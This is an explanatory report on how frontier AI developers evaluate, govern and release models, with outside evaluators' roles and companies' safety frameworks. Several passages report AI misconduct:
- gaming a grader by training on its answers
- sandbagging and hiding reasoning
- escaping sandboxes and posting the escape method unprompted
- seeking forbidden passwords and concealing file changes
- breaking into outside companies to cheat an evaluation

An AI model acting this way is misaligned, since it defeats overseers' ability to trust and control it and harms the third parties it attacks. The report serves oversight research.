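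Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help with biological weapons from 0 to 4. The median was 2, the rating for saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have considered the model plausibly able to help with new kinds of weapon if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given it a 4.

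In another trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and even perfect ones would have been hard to carry out in a laboratory.

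The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it applied safeguards. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, because experts found the model poor at judging which original ideas would work.

The hacking results were much more striking. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in a standard test on each of ten attempts, so the test was too easy to measure its full ability. On a larger test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, nearly always by exploiting the same two flaws. When testers removed those flaws, it found others,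 and used four in all.

These results have limits too. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that normally stops an attack from reaching the rest of the computer. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but nobody was defending the network. The model failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date container.

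Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into usable attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. Epoch AI gathered about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and judged the model a major advance in developing attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AISI also found a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

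Anthropic restricted access to the model, although its policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the Anthropic system card. The card rates catastrophic risks overall as low. The managers deserve credit for the decision, but the framework had a weakness, since it set no threshold for the danger that most worried them. Under the same policy, managers more anxious about a rival could have put the model on sale.

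*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) presents the model's restricted release, called Project Glasswing, as a way to help secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but serious potential for harm, such as developing an attack; and common tasks that criminals might also want done, such as finding flaws. It blocked none of them automatically, because a filter that stopped attackers would also have stopped defenders. Safety therefore depended largely on choosing trustworthy partners and keeping their accounts secure. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind of request and most of the second.

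OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, because of "safety and security concerns", as kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) recalls. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full one that November. OpenAI feared fake news and spam that had not yet appeared, whereas Anthropic had working attacks on real software and gave its model to the organisations best placed to repair the flaws.

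Staged release gives a developer time, but how much depends on what competitors can do. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though the company had no threshold for hacking. Five months later, OpenAI put Astra on general sale with its strongest hacking functions limited, even though the model had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. Crossing a threshold therefore does not by itself prevent a release, though safeguards may have improved enough in between to justify both decisions.

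### Abilities that testers fail to find

Test results depend on how hard the testers try. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model had to make a program run faster. With the usual software around it, Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times as fast, slightly less than the 200-fold improvement that Anthropic equated with eight hours of expert work. With experimental software, the same model made it 427 times as fast, well above the level equated with 40 hours. A company that had tested the model only with the usual software would have greatly underestimated its abilities.

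Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will probably fail a test that allows one try. Given 50 independent tries, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had neither used repeated attempts nor asked the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. Outside testers of Mythos Preview described their results as a lower bound, because the model was still improving at hacking when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

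Other scores are too high. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the answers the grader was using and trained its forecasting program on them. Anthropic checked the records of each attempt and excluded attempts with problems like this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would undermine the whole procedure, since the results would not show the developer how the model behaves or what it can do outside the test. Many tests are easy to spot, because they contain made-up companies, oddly convenient temptations or questions familiar from published benchmarks.

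Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is hiding its abilities or recognises that it is being tested, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. When researchers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so unprompted, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests without mentioning them, and tried suppressing those signals to see how its behaviour changed.

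A test can also miss a problem because it doesn't resemble real work. One test required an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a closed computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, or hid changes to files. Anthropic did not know how serious such behaviour could be when it first gave the model to staff. Its automated audits rarely imitated long sessions on computers connected to a network, where most of the problems occurred.

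Tests can also miss rare behaviour, as with the medical chatbot's dangerous answers. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, so a test of 10,000 sessions would probably have included none. Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places.

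### Results near a threshold

On one long virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was 0.80, so only Mythos Preview reached it, even though the two models performed almost equally well. A different set of attempts could easily have reversed their order.

A sensible rule takes account of the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that a model is really over the threshold, $L$ the expected harm from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, and $C$ the cost of adding them. Assuming that they work, the company should add them when

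$$qL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the harm would be 200 times as large as the cost of preventing it, a probability above 0.5% is enough to justify acting. On this reasoning, a developer should act long before it is sure. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview and known weapons, and OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it had confirmed the Critical rating.

$C$ can be considerable. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems. It estimated that monitoring during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Competition raises $C$ further, because customers who tire of needless refusals can switch to a rival. Competition also gives a company a reason to choose a low value for $q$, and outsiders who see only the published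 scores will find that choice hard to dispute.

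## Who can stop a release, and do the rules hold when a rival moves first?

At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, senior managers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the specialists who advise them work for the same company. Directors or trustees can sometimes intervene. The table shows who formally has which role. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta follow the policies that METR compared in December 2025.

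| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report, and colleagues, who criticise it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | An "appropriate" governance body, such as a council of senior staff |
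| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model before and after adding safeguards | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A group of senior managers |

After approving a Risk Report, Anthropic's two decision-makers send it, with their colleagues' criticisms, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The directors therefore normally see the decision after the executives have made it. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving releases, but the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so it is unclear whether the officer can block a release.

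OpenAI's framework gives directors more explicit powers. A board committee can review managers' decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until its concerns were resolved. Directors can use these powers to stop a launch only if they hear about it in time. Helen Toner has said that she and other OpenAI directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter.

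### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's first public sale of shares, describes an unusual arrangement in which the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, generally elect and can remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against the public interest. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, and the company created the Trust to help with this.

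A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could eventually replace the person who approves releases, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. The trustees have a direct say in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the danger. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

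The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders have much less power to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that they could sue only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and would have to keep at least that percentage until the case ended.

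Sharma also proposes a financial test, in which a board asks before approving a launch what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and executives' pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. It could probably afford to hold back one model for 90 days, but a long pause in development would be much harder to pay for. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's mission would come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

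### What has happened in practice

OpenAI's staff have sometimes stopped work quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work with GPT-6.1 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, within days of the tests that led it to delay the model. It did not say who made the decision. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns behind the delay, according to Beaumont. The company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

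In both cases, management accepted the warning. Cases where managers wanted to go ahead anyway tell us more about the reviewers' power, and the few on record are discouraging. Google launched Bard after its reviewers judged it not ready. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing, in India, before a safety board it shared with OpenAI approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

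In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that a board may be unable to enforce a decision that employees and investors reject, although the dispute was not about a particular release.

A company can also disband the team that advises its decision-makers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

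### Protection for employees who object

Of the policies discussed here, Anthropic's has the most detailed protections for employees. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions and could challenge a misleading public version.

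OpenAI and Microsoft also have channels for raising concerns about their frameworks, and Microsoft's allows anonymous reports. The value of these channels depends partly on what employees can say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

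These channels work best when a company has broken its own rules. Suppose an Anthropic engineer had thought it reckless to sell Mythos Preview to everyone because of its hacking capabilities. The policy had no threshold for hacking, so a general release might not have broken it, and she would have had no breach to report. She could still have argued her case or gone public, but the reporting procedure would have protected her less.

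### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A relative-risk clause lets a developer take competitors into account when it decides how much protection a model needs. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found some version of this in at least six companies' frameworks:

| Company, as of October 2025 | What triggers or shapes the comparison | Conditions in the clause |
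|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (since replaced) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk; urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival; share evidence |
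| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" | None |
| Microsoft | The company considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None |
| Amazon | The company looks for help beyond what public research and tools provide | None |

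OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, comparison with competitors' models is part of the risk assessment itself. A competitor's release could therefore lower a model's risk rating without anyone formally relaxing a safeguard, and outsiders might never notice. Williams and colleagues are less sure how these three companies make the comparison, because their frameworks give little detail.

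Comparisons of this kind can be reasonable. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. But under a relative-risk clause, the comparison can be with the least careful company. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

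To use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, and they know much less about a rival's. Some of the rival's safeguards may be secret or invisible to users. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor.

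Even with perfect information, the total risk often depends on how many models are available. A terrorist may not know which model is most helpful, may find that model hard to run, or may get further by combining two models. Accidents also increase with the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm additional patients.

### How small increases add up

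Suppose the riskiest model on sale has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Three developers each compare their new model with the riskiest one already available, and each considers an extra 0.3 percentage points small. The first releases a model with a 1.3% risk, the second 1.6% and the third 1.9%. Each can truthfully report that its model is only 0.3 points riskier than the riskiest one before it.

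The effect on the total depends on how far the dangers overlap. If only one group of attackers matters, and it always uses the riskiest model, the total rises from 1% to 1.9%. If each model could independently cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping its developer's control, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (0.987 \times 0.984 \times 0.981) \approx 4.7\%$$

even if the original model is no longer in use. In a second round, the three developers would release models with risks of 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.8%. The total would then be 2.8% if the dangers overlapped completely and about 7.3% if they were independent.

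A fixed baseline would cap each model's risk. If every developer had to stay within 0.3 percentage points of the original 1%, no model would exceed 1.3%, however many rounds there were. Three independent models at that level would still create a total risk of about 3.8%, so someone would also have to track the total. Williams and colleagues call the unnoticed accumulation of risk a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

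OpenAI's conditions would prevent part of this, because they require it to remain more protective than its rival. But a careful company could still relax its safeguards until they were almost as weak as a careless rival's. If OpenAI's model had a risk of 0.2% and a rival's had 1.3%, letting OpenAI's rise to 1.2% would increase the combined risk from about 1.5% to 2.5%, assuming the dangers were independent. OpenAI should then reject the change because it would meaningfully increase the overall risk, but whether it did would depend on its own estimate of how much the dangers overlap.

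### The argument against holding back alone

The companies' defence is strongest when the same dangerous ability is already freely available. If attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards, tighter filters on a commercial one may mainly inconvenience honest customers, and the developer could reduce risk more by spending the money elsewhere. OpenAI's clause rests on similar reasoning, since a rival's careless release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

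Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, it may lose its ability to do useful safety research and to affect policy, and the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. The world could then be more dangerous than if the careful developer had continued. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

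The claim about influence is hard to test, and any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make it. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint somewhat reduced the chance of catastrophe, even though the other two kept racing. The model doesn't count the research or political influence that the careful lab might lose, so it can't settle the argument. But it suggests that a company should not assume that stopping alone would be useless.

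To limit the problem, Anthropic has made promises that depend on what competitors do and that apply once it has models that cross its threshold for automated research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

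Both promises depend on evidence that may be hard to get. In a close race with secretive rivals, Anthropic probably wouldn't know that it was well ahead or that everyone else was safe, so neither promise would require it to wait. It says it may pause in other circumstances. It must also disclose in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous, which would at least let readers see whether the total risk was rising.

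### How the promises changed

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but the policy already had exceptions. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

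Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. It says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem among developers, and said it also wanted to keep what had worked in the old policy and make its decisions more transparent.

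*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, explains that one early goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that had promised not to train a more capable model without them would have a strong reason to get them ready. The new policy is meant to preserve some of this pressure through a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself against the list, but missing a goal does not stop a release.

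GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep. It welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both the praise and the concerns seem right. A company that admits it may not stop helps outsiders plan, but it also gives up a promise that employees could have used to oppose a hasty launch.

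Companies have revised some rules shortly before having to meet them. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to withstand, and eight days later it activated that level for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but because the change came so close to the launch, it is hard to tell whether the company adjusted the standard to fit the risk or to fit the security it already had.

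OpenAI restructured its rules in April 2025. Under its first framework, OpenAI (2023) rated a model after accounting for safeguards and allowed a release only if the model rated "medium" or below. If the model was still "critical" after safeguards, the company could not develop it further. Under the current version, OpenAI rates the model's abilities and judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to other policies.

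OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The old rule was easier to check in one respect, because if OpenAI had published a rating of "high" after safeguards, releasing the model would have visibly broken the rule.

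Google DeepMind's wording moved at least slightly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the safety measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". By September it had removed that sentence, though it still argued that some measures have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Incidents can also lead companies to tighten their rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision OpenAI announced in August to the breach and to Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI said its new safeguards would help set the pace of development. Over the past two years, the companies have mostly become less willing to promise in advance that they will stop, but they have also added monitoring, reports and reviews.

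### Two outside ratings

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks themselves, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

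The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest for governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could fix much of this without new science, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

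Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a clear limit, an outsider can't easily show that a company has exceeded it, and a clause about competitors is even harder to police. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

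Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what it should. They accept that the scoring involved judgement, and three of them co-wrote the model of risk management behind the criteria. Most importantly, a company's documents may not match its practice. It may have an effective reviewer whom it never mentions, or an impressive procedure that managers ignore when a launch is due. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't show how the new version would score.

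The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, assesses companies more broadly. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, many of them about conduct outside the written framework, and a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades. The Index is therefore better suited to identifying a company whose behaviour falls short of its documents. SaferAI's method is better for finding what a written policy leaves out, because it gives each company a score, a quotation and a suggested improvement on each criterion.

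## What can outside evaluators check?

Ratings of safety frameworks depend on what companies publish, while outside evaluators can test a model themselves, compare a company's public claims with its private data, or try to defeat its internal monitoring. But the company usually decides what they may see and for how long, and it can often remove details from their reports.

### How a test is arranged

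Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked METR to assess how well the model could do AI research. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) could send the model requests and read its written reasoning for ten business days. It ran a small number of tests, including open-ended research and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a tight budget.

Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR could compare this information with trends in earlier models, which might expose an odd figure, but it could not rerun the benchmarks in two weeks. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

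The version of the model that evaluators test matters as much as the time they have. They can verify whether the safeguards work only by testing the finished version, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not verify this for GPT-5.5.

Terms differ between arrangements, even when the same two organisations are involved. The table compares four of METR's arrangements with Anthropic. It is based on METR's own notes on independence and, for the last row, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

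| METR's work | What Anthropic let it see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, published 1 September | The model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Review of a Risk Report's section on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not already public |
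| Evaluators in Anthropic's offices, announced 15 October | Internal tools, much as its own risk staff see them | No veto; can redact within agreed categories |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto can still mislead readers without changing any review. If it blocks the two most critical of ten honest reviews, the public sees only the other eight and gets too favourable a picture.

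Outside evaluators do publish unfavourable reviews, though. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that these had been updated (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

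CAISI's agreements with AI developers let it test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from elsewhere in government can take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. When NIST announced the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before a release or whether any changed a developer's plans, and it described the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

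METR can't easily offer classified testing. A tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous. METR exists to inform the public, whereas CAISI also has other purposes, such as informing the government about international competition in AI. The government might therefore test a company's model thoroughly while outsiders learn almost nothing about the test.

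AISI is also a government body and has published some of its results, including those from its tests of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. METR, a private evaluator, is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

Government testers don't need a company's money, but they do depend on politicians. Axios reported that officials had been expected to shift CAISI's focus from safety to speeding up AI, although it kept testing. One director, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

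### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's most revealing work in 2026 was on Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, such as a doubling of its pace of progress. Nobody could check whether Anthropic had reached that threshold by using a model. Anthropic's unreleased models count towards its pace, so an outsider who watches only launches would miss part of it.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's time. Anthropic showed them training data and metrics, computing power, staff numbers, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased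 models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it checked Anthropic's records rather than the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks:

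$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{yearly gain in score since October 2025}}{\text{yearly gain in score before}}$$

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. But the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If its normal gain was 13 points, the acceleration would be about 1.5. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included every developer's models.

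METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. Even if they were right, the company need not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

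$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

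Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster research could intensify competition between developers. But withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decided what to remove.

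Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The figure would have been valuable because the race models predict that competition shifts computing power away from safety, and there is very little public data on the split.

### A factor of two

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied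 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but also thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its assessment, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

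The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it does not show that the August models were dangerous. But Anthropic's public wording hid how close the result was to the threshold. Readers had reason to want to know, because Anthropic's framework ties stronger security and monitoring to this threshold, along with its conditional promises to delay.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, which covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have prompted the statement, or Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

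### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. They may publish their findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto publication. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

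Other companies have accepted less, at least in public. The signatories of the White House Accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting them work on its premises. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outsiders. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

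An embedded evaluator can't stop a release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority that METR has. Gyges is right about formal power, but Anthropic's trustees, its employees and the press can all act on what METR publishes, and the comparison of the two August reports gave them findings they could use.

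Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could show rivals what a company has built, but this would mean revealing much the same details that Anthropic redacted. An evaluator might avoid revealing them by reporting only whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Investigators later found that the models had also breached a second company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, and Meta also reported an incident. Both cases followed a contractor's mistake. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, 2026, in *'We can't trust them completely'*).

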